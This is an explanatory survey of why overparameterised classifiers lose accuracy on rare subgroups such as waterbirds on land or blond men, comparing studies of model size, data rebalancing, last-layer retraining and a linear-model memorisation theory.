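# Accuracy on under-represented subgroups in overparameterised classifiers, and whether correcting the output layer restores it

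## Subgroups, overparameterised classifiers and the last layer

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as the kind of bird in a photograph or whether an online comment is toxic or harmless. Developers usually judge a classifier by its average accuracy, the share of test examples it labels correctly, but a high average can hide low accuracy on some kind of example that was rare in the training data. This often happens with neural networks that have enough parameters to fit every training example.

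The usual test case is Waterbirds, an image dataset with two labels, waterbird and landbird. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). They put 95% of each kind of bird on the matching background and 5% on the other. The counts below, for the 4,795 training images, come from *Mind the GAP* (2024). The accuracies in the last column are invented to illustrate a hypothetical classifier.

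| Group | Training images | Share | Invented accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 80% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 40% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 95% |

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) and *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) print these four numbers with both the birds and the backgrounds exchanged, so that the 3,498 images become waterbirds on water and the 56 become landbirds on water. The exchanged labels are wrong, because the dataset's makers give the smallest group as 56 waterbirds on land.

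With each group weighted by its share of the training data, the imaginary classifier has an average accuracy of 96.7%. If it misclassified every waterbird on land, the average would still be 96.2%. Sagawa and colleagues built the test set so that half of each kind of bird appears on land and half on water, which gives them 642 test images of waterbirds on land. But they weight the averages they report by the training shares. A plain average over the same test images would be 84.6% for the imaginary classifier.

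### Definitions

A group is the set of examples that share a label y and an attribute a, here the bird and the background. A minority group is one that is rare in the training data, whatever its share of the world outside. The worst-group accuracy of a classifier f is its lowest accuracy over all groups g:

worst-group accuracy = min over g of Pr( f(x) = y, given that (x, y) belongs to g )

The imaginary classifier's worst-group accuracy is 40%. Many papers, including *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020), report worst-group error, which is 100% minus worst-group accuracy.

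The standard way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It looks for the model with the lowest average loss over the n training examples,

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ),

where ℓ(x, y) measures how far the model's scores for x are from favouring the right label y. Waterbirds on land supply 56 of the 4,795 terms in that sum, so errors on them cost very little.

A core feature, such as the bird's appearance in Waterbirds, determines the label. A spurious feature, such as the background, only matches the label in most of the training data. A rule using only the background, with "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land, would label 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly, or 95%. On the balanced test set, the same rule would score exactly 50% overall and 0% in both minority groups.

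An overparameterised classifier, also called an interpolating one, has enough parameters to reach zero error on its training data. *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation*, by Menon, Rawat and Kumar, describes such models as having far more parameters than training samples. The two descriptions usually apply to the same networks, but a strong penalty on the size of the weights, or stopping training early, can keep a large network from fitting all its training data.

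A network with zero training error cannot be using the background rule alone, because that rule mislabels 240 training images (184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land). The small share of these groups in the ERM sum is therefore only part of the explanation. In the 2019 experiments, networks correctly labelled at least 99.9% of the training images in even the worst group, and the gap between groups appeared on new images.

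### Three more datasets

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, with 162,770 in the training set. The classifier must tell blond hair from other hair, and the attribute is gender, recorded as male or female. The rare group is blond men, with 1,387 training images, compared with 22,880 of blond women, 66,874 of non-blond men and 71,629 of non-blond women.

MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the classifier must decide whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it (entailment) or does neither. The attribute is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", which are common in the contradictions. The rare group is the entailments that contain one of these words, which make up 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs.

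CivilComments is a set of comments on online articles, each labelled as toxic or non-toxic and marked for whether it mentions any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Black, White, Christian, Muslim and other religions. The rare groups are toxic comments that mention a given identity. *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark collection that the usual test comes from, uses a toxic and a non-toxic group for each identity. These 16 groups overlap because one comment can mention several identities.

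Worst-group accuracy on these datasets can be measured on few examples. CelebA's test set has 180 blond men, so each photograph accounts for more than half a percentage point of that group's accuracy.

### Rare, and rare with a misleading attribute

A group can be rare even when nothing in its examples suggests the wrong label. Suppose the Waterbirds dataset had the same 1,113 waterbirds and 3,682 landbirds, but half of each kind were on water and half on land. The background would then carry no information about the label. Waterbirds would still be under-represented, though, and a classifier that was unsure about a bird would be right more often if it guessed "landbird". In the real dataset, a waterbird on land has two disadvantages, a rare label and a background typical of landbirds.

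Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, separate the two with Bayes' theorem. They treat an input x as a set of core features x_core plus an attribute a, and write the probability of a label as a product of three factors:

P(y | x) = [ P(x_core | y) / P(x_core) ] × [ P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core) ] × P(y)

The first factor is the evidence from the core features, the second is the effect of the attribute, and the third is the frequency of the label. The group counts give the size of the second and third. Among training images with a land background, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 62 to 1. That ratio is the product of 3.3 (landbirds are 3.3 times as common overall) and 18.9 (a landbird is 18.9 times as likely as a waterbird to have land behind it). The same arithmetic works for the other datasets. In the table, a number above 1 favours the wrong label. The CivilComments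 row uses the coarser version of Idrissi and colleagues, in which a single attribute records whether a comment mentions any of the eight identities.

| Group | Wrong label | From label frequency | From the attribute | Combined odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | landbird | 3.3 | 18.9 | 62 |
| Landbirds on water | waterbird | 0.3 | 19.0 | 5.7 |
| Blond men | not blond | 5.7 | 8.4 | 48 |
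| Entailments with a negation word | contradiction | 1.0 | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| Toxic comments that mention an identity | non-toxic | 7.8 | 0.65 | 5.1 |

The four benchmarks pose different problems. Waterbirds on land and blond men are disadvantaged by both their label and their attribute, and balancing the labels alone would remove only the smaller disadvantage. In MultiNLI the three labels are equally common, so the whole disadvantage comes from the attribute.

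In CivilComments, unlike the other datasets, the correlation reduces accuracy on a large group, the 90,337 harmless comments that mention an identity. A classifier that learns the correlation will flag harmless comments as toxic because of the identity they mention. Toxic comments that mention an identity are few because toxic comments are few, and the mention makes it more likely to label them correctly. *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (2020) reports that about 28% of the comments about Black people are labelled toxic, against about 11% of all comments.

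Researchers disagree about how to classify these datasets. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) treats all four as examples of spurious correlation. Yang and colleagues reserve that term for Waterbirds and CelebA, and classify MultiNLI and CivilComments as imbalance only. The counts support this for CivilComments. MultiNLI is harder to classify because its attribute effect is nearly as strong as CelebA's. But negation words occur in only 7% of its training pairs, while 42% of CelebA's training images show men, so a network gains much less overall from relying on negation words. A remedy that works on Waterbirds may well help less on MultiNLI.

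### Hidden features and the last layer

Neural classifiers of this kind have two parts. A long stack of layers turns the input x into a list of numbers h(x), the hidden features, which many papers call the representation or embedding. The last layer then computes a raw score, or logit, for each class,

w·h(x) + b,

with one weight in w for every hidden feature and a constant b. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. With two classes only the difference between the logits counts, so a single w and b will do: the answer is "waterbird" if w·h(x) + b is above zero and "landbird" otherwise. The last layer is tiny. In ResNet-50, the image network that most Waterbirds and CelebA experiments use, h(x) has 2,048 entries, so a two-class last layer has 4,098 parameters in a network of more than 23 million.

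With this split, experiments can investigate why a network fails on waterbirds on land. h(x) may lack the information the network needs, or it may contain that information while w and b give it too little weight.

Suppose a toy network has two hidden features: s, which is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and t, which is +1 for a water background and −1 for land. The last layer computes s + 2t and predicts "waterbird" if the result is positive. It classifies a landbird on land (−3) and a waterbird on water (+3) correctly, but gets a waterbird on land (−1) and a landbird on water (+1) wrong. Changing the last layer to 2s + t makes all four predictions correct without changing the hidden features. But if the network had never formed s, a waterbird on land and a landbird on land would have identical hidden features, and no choice of w and b could tell them apart.

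Real networks can fall anywhere between these two cases, and zero training error is not enough to determine where. If a network labels every training image correctly, its hidden features must separate those images by class, including the minority ones, because the last layer receives only those features. But the separation may depend on accidental details of the 56 training photographs of waterbirds in forests, which do not help the network classify new ones.

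Menon and colleagues ask whether the bias lies in the representation layers or the classification layer, and conclude that standard training produces reasonable representations. Kirichenko and colleagues similarly hold that networks trained with ERM often learn the core features well even when they perform poorly on minority groups, and that the last layer can give the spurious features too much weight. In earlier experiments, by contrast, networks ignored a complex feature when a simple one predicted the label.

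### Four remedies

The proposed corrections differ in which part of the classifier they touch.

- Rebalancing the training data gives rare groups more weight in training, or discards examples from the larger groups, and so can change h, w and b together.
- Rescaling the output scores, in its commonest form, divides all logits by one constant, which changes the classifier's stated confidence and never its predicted label.
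- Moving the decision threshold for each group leaves h, w and b alone and changes the cut-off, with a different one for each value of the attribute.
- Retraining the last layer keeps h fixed and fits a new w and b, usually on held-out data.

Some of the terms used here have more than one meaning. Idrissi and colleagues use "reweighting" to mean sampling examples from rare groups more often, while Kirichenko and colleagues use "deep feature reweighting" to mean fitting a new last layer on data with equal numbers of examples from each group. "Calibration" strictly means agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, but some writers use it for any correction of the output.

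The four remedies have different effects on the toy network. Its waterbirds on land score −1, and dividing by a positive constant leaves them below zero. Lowering the threshold to −2 for every image would classify them correctly but leave the landbirds on water wrong. Two thresholds, −2 for land backgrounds and +2 for water, get all four groups right, but only if the background of each new image is known. A new last layer that computes 2s + t also gets all four groups right, without that knowledge. If s is missing from the hidden features, neither the thresholds nor the new last layer can help. Of the four remedies, only rebalancing might add s, because it retrains the whole network.

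## How large the gaps are, and whether larger models widen them

Under empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the gap between average and worst-group accuracy ranges from less than 2 percentage points to more than 45. In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues trained a network on CelebA that averaged 95.4% accuracy but misclassified more than half of its worst group. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reports worst-group accuracies for ERM of 39.5% on Waterbirds, 58.4% on CelebA and 67.5% on MultiNLI. Random guessing would score 50% on either image dataset, so the Waterbirds result is below chance.

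Much smaller gaps are possible on the same data. *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (2022) reports an ERM classifier with 92.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, against 94.1% on average. The study used ordinary ERM with data augmentation (random alterations of the training images) and a well-chosen pretrained network (one already trained on another, usually much larger, dataset). But 92.6% was its best ERM result, and a developer who used whichever pretrained network was available might do far worse. The same approach left a wide gap on FMoW, a set of satellite photographs whose groups are regions of the world.

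Medical records give a more ordinary case than Waterbirds, where the correlation is artificial. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on two clinical datasets. The first, MIMIC-IV, holds intensive-care records in which some combinations of race and gender are rare. The second, GRACE, is an international registry of patients with acute coronary syndrome, in which some combinations of age and gender are rare.

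| Data and classifier (all ERM) | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, wide ResNet10 | 95.4% | below 50% | over 45 | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Waterbirds, fixed ResNet18 features | 95.8% | about 56% | about 40 | Sagawa and colleagues |
| FMoW, best pretrained network | 57.1% | 40.2% | 16.9 | *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* |
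| MIMIC-IV | 80.0% | 72.1% | 7.9 | Gourabathina and colleagues |
| GRACE | 95.1% | 93.3% | 1.8 | Gourabathina and colleagues |
| Waterbirds, best pretrained network | 94.1% | 92.6% | 1.5 | *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* |

Commercial products have shown large gaps too. In *Gender Shades* (2018), which Pham and colleagues cite, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' gender classifiers and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, against at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Pham and colleagues also describe medical imaging models that detected a collapsed lung by relying on the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat it, and did poorly on patients who had not yet been treated. Neither case isolates the effect of model size, which requires experiments that vary only the size.

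### Larger models with upweighted minority groups

Sagawa and colleagues varied the size of models whose training already tried to close the gap. Their objective multiplies the loss on each example by 1/p, where p is the share of the training data that the example's group makes up:

(1/n) Σᵢ (1/p_g(i)) ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ), where g(i) is the group of example i.

Every group then contributes equally to the sum. One image of a waterbird on land counts as much as 62 images of landbirds on land, and one image of a blond man counts as much as 52 images of non-blond women. The method needs a group label for every training image, but not for new images.

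On CelebA they trained a ResNet10, a small image network, from scratch and varied its width, which sets the number of channels in each layer, from 1 to 96. On Waterbirds they used a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and kept it fixed. They multiplied its output x by a random matrix W with m rows, set negative entries to zero, and trained only a linear layer on the resulting m numbers, without regularisation. On Waterbirds, "model size" therefore means m, the number of random features, which they varied from 1 to 10,000.

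| Model, trained with upweighted groups | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, wide networks that fit every training image | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, models that fit every training image | 0% | 42.4% at best |

On both datasets, average test error fell as the models grew, so a developer choosing by that average alone would have picked a model that did badly on blond men or on waterbirds in forests. Worst-group error was lowest in models too small to fit their training data.

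This result is easy to misquote as one about standard training (ERM). *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024), for example, describes it as a finding about ERM on imbalanced classes. When Sagawa and colleagues trained the same models with plain ERM, worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds at every model size, which left little room for it to rise as models grew.

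On Waterbirds, increasing model size removed most of the benefit of upweighting. Upweighting brought worst-group error down from about 44% to 26.6% in the best small model, but only to 42.4%, close to the ERM level, in the best model that fit every training image. Once a model makes no errors on its training data, changing how heavily those errors are weighted has little effect.

In the Waterbirds experiment, the ResNet18 stayed fixed, so its output held the same information about each bird at every value of m. A model with 10,000 random features could have matched a good small model by giving 90 of them that model's weights and the rest a weight of zero. Instead, training produced weights that did much worse on the rare group. The extra error therefore came from how training fitted the linear layer, not from a loss of information in the features below it. The CelebA experiment does not support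 the same conclusion, because the whole network changed with width.

Sagawa and colleagues also tested whether extra parameters raise worst-group error by themselves or only by letting the model fit every training example. They added a strong penalty on the size of the weights, (λ/2)‖w‖² with λ = 0.1, compared with 0.0001 for the earlier CelebA networks and no penalty for the Waterbirds models. Large models could then no longer reach zero training error, and with upweighting their worst-group error fell well below that of equally large models without the strong penalty. Larger models now seemed to do better than smaller ones on Waterbirds, but a small network was still the best on CelebA. The penalty did not help plain ERM, which still had high worst-group error at every size. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from fitting every training example, although the penalty did not remove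 all of it on CelebA.

### Larger models with standard training

Developers often do not know which groups are in their data, so they cannot upweight them. Pham and colleagues therefore studied the effect of model size under plain ERM, using a much wider range of networks. They varied the depth of ResNets (18 to 152 layers) and of VGG networks, an older image architecture. They also varied the width of ResNet18 and of MobileNet, a network designed for phones, and both the depth and width of BERT, a language network. For ResNet and BERT, they compared pretrained with random starting weights. They used Waterbirds, MultiNLI, the usual CelebA task and a second CelebA task in which the network must detect lipstick and the misleading attribute is earrings.

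They trained every network until it fit its training data almost perfectly, and averaged each group's error over the last ten epochs (passes through the training data). They also reshuffled the data between the training, validation and test sets to check that a trend did not depend on one particular split.

Increasing the size of pretrained networks steadily reduced worst-group error on Waterbirds and MultiNLI and made no clear difference on either CelebA task. For networks trained from random starting weights, size had a negligible effect on all the datasets. Worst-group error did not rise noticeably with network size in any series, and Pham and colleagues advise developers who lack group labels to use larger pretrained models.

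Their most specific number is hard to interpret. They write that ResNet152 "decreases the worst-group error by approximately 18.39%" on Waterbirds compared with ResNet18, but they do not say whether this is in percentage points or a proportion of ResNet18's error, and they only plot the two errors on a graph. A separate table implies a worst-group error of 60.5% for ERM on Waterbirds, without naming the network. If that were ResNet18's error, ResNet152's would be 42.1% if the decrease is in percentage points, or 49.4% if it is proportional. Either would be a real improvement, but the classifier would still be wrong on more than four in ten birds in its worst group.

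An informal replication supports the same conclusion. *the effects of scale on worst-group performance* (2022), a set of public research notes that grew out of a course project, averages results for pretrained ResNets under ERM over 11 random seeds. As model size increased, the gap between groups shrank slightly on Waterbirds and showed no consistent trend on CelebA. An earlier round with one run per setting had found no consistent trends, which is a reason to distrust any effect of model size estimated from single runs.

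In *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022) summarise the evidence more optimistically, saying that overparameterised ERM models perform better on minority groups when the groups are unknown. This overstates the findings of Pham and colleagues, who saw an improvement only with pretrained weights and only on two of four tasks.

### Why the two studies disagree less than they seem to

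The two studies differ in what training minimises, in the weights that the networks start from and in what "larger" means.

| Experiment | Training | Starting weights | What grows | Worst group as size grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, CelebA | groups upweighted | random | width of the network | gets worse |
| Sagawa and colleagues, Waterbirds | groups upweighted | fixed pretrained network | number of random features | gets worse |
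| Sagawa and colleagues, both datasets | ERM | as above | as above | poor throughout |
| Pham and colleagues, Waterbirds and MultiNLI | ERM | pretrained | depth and width | improves |
| Pham and colleagues, both CelebA tasks | ERM | pretrained | depth and width | about the same |
| Pham and colleagues, all four tasks | ERM | random | depth and width | about the same |

The training objective accounts for most of the conflict. Pham and colleagues tested this directly by repeating the 2020 experiments with the same kinds of model and the same ways of varying size, but training with ERM instead of upweighting. Without the upweighting, larger size no longer did harm. On CelebA's blond-hair task, worst-group error fell towards 50% as the networks widened. On Waterbirds, it fell as they added random features, then stayed around 50% beyond a thousand features.

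Pretraining explains why size can help. Replacing a pretrained ResNet18 with a pretrained ResNet152 adds parameters, but it also provides a network that has learned more from ImageNet before it is trained on the waterbird images. With better features for recognising birds, the classifier relies less on the background. Adding random features to a fixed ResNet18 gives the classifier more room to memorise but no new information about birds. Larger models trained from random starting weights did not help, which supports this explanation.

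The two sets of experiments also cover different ranges of model size. The 2020 experiments start with models far too small to fit their training data, and those models get good results because they cannot fit it. Pham and colleagues mostly compared networks that could all fit nearly all of their training data. Going from a quarter-width ResNet18 to a full-width one does not cross the point at which training error reaches zero, so such a comparison could easily miss a harm that begins there.

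Neither study upweighted the groups while increasing the size of a pretrained network, the combination a developer with group labels would most want to know about. Large ERM models were no better than large upweighted ones, so it would be wrong to conclude that upweighting makes large models unfair. When Sagawa and colleagues discarded examples until the groups were equal in size, larger models did better on the worst group.

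### Newer pretrained networks

LaBonte and colleagues came closer to that missing combination by balancing the class labels, which requires no group labels. They fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, a 2023 image network, and five sizes of BERT, continuing to train all the weights. The models ranged from 3.4 million to about 100 million parameters. Training was not stopped early, so networks that could fit all the training data usually did.

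With a suitable label-balancing method, larger networks were generally more accurate on the worst group, by up to 12 points among networks that fit all their training data and up to 40 points among those that did not. On Waterbirds and CelebA, worst-group accuracy kept improving well past the size at which networks first fit all the training data. On CivilComments, it declined slightly beyond that size. No BERT model in the series reached zero training error on MultiNLI, which needs no label balancing.

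When the labels were not balanced, or were balanced by an unsuitable method, increasing model size either left worst-group accuracy unchanged or reduced it, most severely on CivilComments. Average accuracy rose with model size whether or not the labels were balanced.

This is hard to reconcile with the steady improvement that Pham and colleagues found on Waterbirds without any balancing. LaBonte and colleagues reran those ResNet experiments with their own training settings. On Waterbirds, the trend with size was much better when they balanced the labels, whether they trained the whole network or only the last layer. On CelebA, balancing raised accuracy at every size but didn't change the trend, although ConvNeXt-V2 had improved with size on that dataset. The two teams used different optimisers and learning rates, and nobody has separated the effects of these choices from that of the architecture.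 The effect of size on a rare group is evidently small enough for ordinary training choices to change its direction.

### Limiting what fine-tuning can change

If extra parameters let a network memorise its rare examples, fine-tuning fewer of them might help. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to do that. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and learns a correction to it,

W + BA,

where B has only r columns and A only r rows. For a matrix of 768 by 768 entries, which is typical of the image network ViT-Base, full fine-tuning adjusts 589,824 numbers. LoRA with r = 8 adjusts 12,288, about 2% as many.

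*On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (2024) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on subgroups and reports no consistent difference. The accuracy of the worst subgroup and the gap between the best and worst were about the same for both methods. There were exceptions with ViT-Base. For instance, LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning on Black people when classifying age from faces. That difference disappeared with Swin-v2-Large, a stronger pretrained network.

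This result is consistent with the idea that memorising causes the gap. LoRA trained fewer parameters but matched full fine-tuning on both the training data and new data, although some tasks needed a higher r. The strong penalty in the 2020 experiments, by contrast, made the network fit its training data less closely, and that change helped the rare groups. These measurements do not show that LoRA will either protect or harm minority groups as a side effect.

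### Vision-language models

The largest recent comparison uses vision-language models, such as CLIP, without fine-tuning them. Such a model has one network that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for text. Its developers train both on captioned images from the web so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. To use the model as a classifier, one writes a description of each class, such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair", and picks the class whose text vector is most similar to the image's vector. In this method, called zero-shot classification, the text vectors serve as the last layer.

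Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, used this method to test 194 public models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. They used ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars, which is a set of composite pictures with two misleading attributes. Each UrbanCars picture shows an urban car (such as a sedan) or a rural one (such as a pickup truck) with an urban or rural background and an urban or rural object (such as a traffic light or a cow). Of the eight resulting groups, the hardest are those where the car matches neither the background nor the object.

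These models never train on CelebA or UrbanCars, so zero training error on the task is not a factor, and any misleading associations must come from the web data. The results show whether larger models have better features for rare combinations, not the effect of memorising 56 waterbirds.

The table gives rank correlations between size and accuracy across the models. A value of 1 would mean that the larger model was always more accurate, and a value of 0 would mean that size and accuracy were unrelated. The last row comes from sets of models that differ only in size.

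| | ImageNet, average accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Mean change from a smaller to a larger model | +2.6 points | −0.6 points | −4.2 points |

Across all the models, size correlates with better worst-group accuracy on CelebA, but the advantage disappears when everything else is equal. Larger models tend to have more and better training data, which probably explains much of the correlation.

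The comparisons by Sarridis and colleagues show no dependable effect of model size on worst-group accuracy, which is a reason not to count on scale to close the gap. They report that scaling reduces worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by 4.2 points on average, but the larger model did better in 12 of the 26 comparisons, worse in 13, and tied in one. Nine of the 26 involve SigLIP and SigLIP2, two related families from Google, and in those the larger model was worse by 14.9 points on average. In the other 17 it was better by about 1.5 points. Even for a single pair of models, the direction can depend on image resolution. With MetaCLIP2 training data, the larger model was 6 points better at 224 pixels and 46 points worse at 378. The CelebA change of −0.6 points amounts to about one test photograph of a blond man.

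Larger models seem to get better at using context, which helps only when the context matches the car. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 for cars that matched both their background and the accompanying object, and 0.16 for cars that matched neither. The correlation between the amount of training data and accuracy was almost the same for both groups, at 0.53 and 0.54.

The quality of the training data also seems to matter. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered dataset, averaged 78.7% accuracy on the worst group of UrbanCars, against 54.1% for models trained on the similarly large but unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B. These averages do not hold the architecture fixed, so they do not show that curation alone caused the difference, which is what Sarridis and colleagues conclude. Models trained on curated and larger datasets still tended to do better when the architecture was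 held fixed.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to choosing among these models. One SigLIP model and a larger CLIP model scored almost the same on ImageNet, at 83.1% and 83.0%, but on the worst group of UrbanCars the SigLIP model scored 86.4% and the CLIP model 31.2%.

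## Why a model that fits everything may memorise the minority

Large models trained with upweighted groups learned worse parameters than they could have. Sagawa and colleagues looked for the reason in how training settles on one solution when many fit the data perfectly, and they analysed this in a linear model.

### Core, spurious and noise features

Each example in their model has a label y and an attribute a, both either +1 or −1. In the majority groups a = y, and in the minority groups a = −y. The input has three parts:

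- a core feature, x_core, which is a normally distributed number with mean y and variance σ²_core
- a spurious feature, x_spu, which is normally distributed with mean a and variance σ²_spu
- N noise features, x_noise, each with mean 0 and variance σ²_noise/N, which carry no information about the label or the attribute.

The noise features represent accidental details in a photograph, such as the exact pattern of leaves behind one bird. Their number, N, sets the size of the model. With N = 0, the model has only two weights and cannot fit all its training data. When N is far larger than the number of training examples, n, the noise vectors of any two examples are almost perpendicular. Adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to the weights therefore changes that example's score and barely affects any other. Sagawa and colleagues call this memorising the example.

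The classifier predicts the sign of w·x, and for large N infinitely many weight vectors w get every training label right. Gradient descent on the logistic loss, the usual loss for two classes, leads to a particular one of them. As training continues, the direction of w approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier, the linear separator whose nearest training point is as far away as possible. Up to scale, that classifier solves

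minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

Upweighting the minority does not change this limit. What matters is which features allow a perfect fit with the smallest norm ‖w‖.

### What memorising adds to the norm

The noise part of the solution is a weighted sum of the training examples' noise vectors, Σᵢ αᵢ x_noise,i. These vectors are nearly perpendicular and each has a squared length of about σ²_noise, so the noise part adds about σ²_noise Σᵢ αᵢ² to ‖w‖². Every memorised example therefore increases the norm.

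Take a model that ignores the core feature. A moderate weight on x_spu is enough to fit the majority, where the spurious feature is close to the label. The same weight gives every minority example a score with the wrong sign, so each needs an αᵢ large enough to cancel that score and bring the total up to 1. Proposition 1 of Sagawa and colleagues shows that some separator of this kind has

‖w‖² ≤ γ₁² + γ₂ n_min / σ²_noise,

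where n_min is the number of minority examples and γ₁ and γ₂ are positive constants.

Now take a model that ignores the spurious feature. The core feature is noisy, so it falls short on a constant fraction of all examples, in the majority as well as the minority, and the model has to memorise those. By Proposition 2, every such separator has

‖w‖² ≥ γ₃ n / σ²_noise,

where γ₃ is another positive constant. The norm needed with the spurious feature grows with the size of the minority, and the norm needed with the core feature grows with the whole training set. If the minority is small enough, the spurious feature gives the smaller norm. New minority examples have new noise vectors, which the memorised weights barely affect, so the spurious feature decides their labels and usually gets them wrong.

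### A count with 1,000 examples

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, 950 in the majority and 50 in the minority. The spurious feature equals the attribute exactly, and the core feature has a standard deviation of 1. A normally distributed number with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 is negative 15.9% of the time, so the core feature indicates the wrong label for about 159 examples. A model using only the spurious feature therefore has fewer examples to memorise than one using only the core feature, 50 rather than about 159. If the majority and minority had 500 examples each, the model using the core feature would have fewer to memorise, still about 159 compared with 500.

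This count leaves out margins. The constraint requires a score of at least 1, not just the right sign. An example that the core feature classifies correctly by only a small margin therefore still needs a little memorising, and one that it misclassifies by a large margin needs a lot. The table also gives a calculation that includes margins, for noise vectors that are exactly perpendicular and have length 1.

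| | 950 majority, 50 minority | 500 and 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples the spurious rule gets wrong | 50 | 500 |
| Examples the core rule gets wrong | about 159 | about 159 |
| Smallest ‖w‖² using only the spurious feature | 191 | 1,000 |
| Smallest ‖w‖² using only the core feature | 463 | 463 |
| Error on new minority examples when w can use both features | about 79% | 16% |

Margins considerably change the amount of memorising needed, because about 68% of examples now need some under the core rule, but they leave the order the same. The last row matters most because a real model need not use a single feature. With 50 minority examples, the smallest-norm solution gives the spurious feature almost twice the weight of the core feature, so it misclassifies about four in five new minority examples. When the majority and minority parts are equal in size, it gives the spurious feature no weight.

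### Theorem 1

Sagawa and colleagues prove a general version that allows for every separator, including those that use both features. For large enough N, and with high probability over the training data, the maximum-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 if

- the majority's share of the training data is at least 1 − 1/2001
- σ²_core ≥ 1
- σ²_spu ≤ 1 / (16 log(100 n_maj)), where n_maj is the number of majority examples
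- σ²_noise ≤ n_maj / 600²
- n_min ≥ 100.

For the small model (N = 0), the worst-group error is provably below 1/4 as the majority and the minority both grow without limit. The proof assumes upweighted groups, a majority share of exactly 1 − 1/2001, σ²_core = 1 and σ²_spu = 0.

The theorem's conditions require at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority example, and so more than 200,000 examples in all. At that size, the spurious feature's standard deviation could be at most about 0.06. The theorem therefore doesn't cover any of the usual benchmarks; in Waterbirds, for example, the ratio is 19 to 1. The worked example has that same ratio and an error of 79%, which suggests that the harm occurs under much weaker conditions and that the stricter ones are needed only for the proof.

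The small model also needs upweighting to do well. Plain ERM with the same two features would learn that the attribute alone shifts the odds by 2,000 to 1, and would misclassify about 99.7% of the minority. This agrees with the image experiments, where plain ERM did badly on the worst group at every model size. So the theorem compares a small and a large model that are both upweighted, and upweighting can correct the minority errors only in the small one.

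This model does not learn features. The core feature is available from the start, and the failure comes entirely from the weights on it, which correspond to a network's last layer.

### Simulations that vary the data

To see which properties of the data cause the harm, Sagawa and colleagues simulated a less artificial version with no separate noise features. Each of the 3,000 examples had 100 core features and 100 spurious ones, and a model could memorise an example through the noise in these features. As in their Waterbirds experiment, the model was a linear classifier on random features with the groups upweighted. By default, the majority made up 90% of the data, and the variance was 100 for the core features and 1 for the spurious ones.

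The lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, came from a small model that could not fit all its training data. In large models, worst-group error levelled off at around 55%, although their average error was lower. Repeating the smallest-norm calculation behind the table above with a 10% minority gives about 59%, fairly close to the simulated 55%.

They then varied the majority share and the ratio r = σ²_core / σ²_spu, which measures how informative the spurious features are compared with the core ones.

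| Change to the data | Effect of a larger model on the worst group | Effect on small models |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious features replaced by noise centred on zero | helps | – |
| Majority and minority equal in size | helps: large models beat every small one | – |
| Larger majority share | more harmful | worst-group error rises |
| r below 1 | does not make large models worse than small ones | little change |
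| Higher r | more harmful | little change |

Large models did worse than small ones only when the majority share and r were both high enough. This is as expected from the counting argument, since a model using the spurious rule has to memorise more examples when the minority is larger, and a model using the core rule has to memorise fewer when the core features are less noisy.

As Sagawa and colleagues point out, the simulations and the theorem both assume that the spurious feature is less noisy, which is why the model relies on it. In a photograph, the bird may determine the label perfectly and still be harder for a network to pick up than the water. The network would then use the bird if it relied on the feature with fewer exceptions.

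### A theory in which size helps the minority

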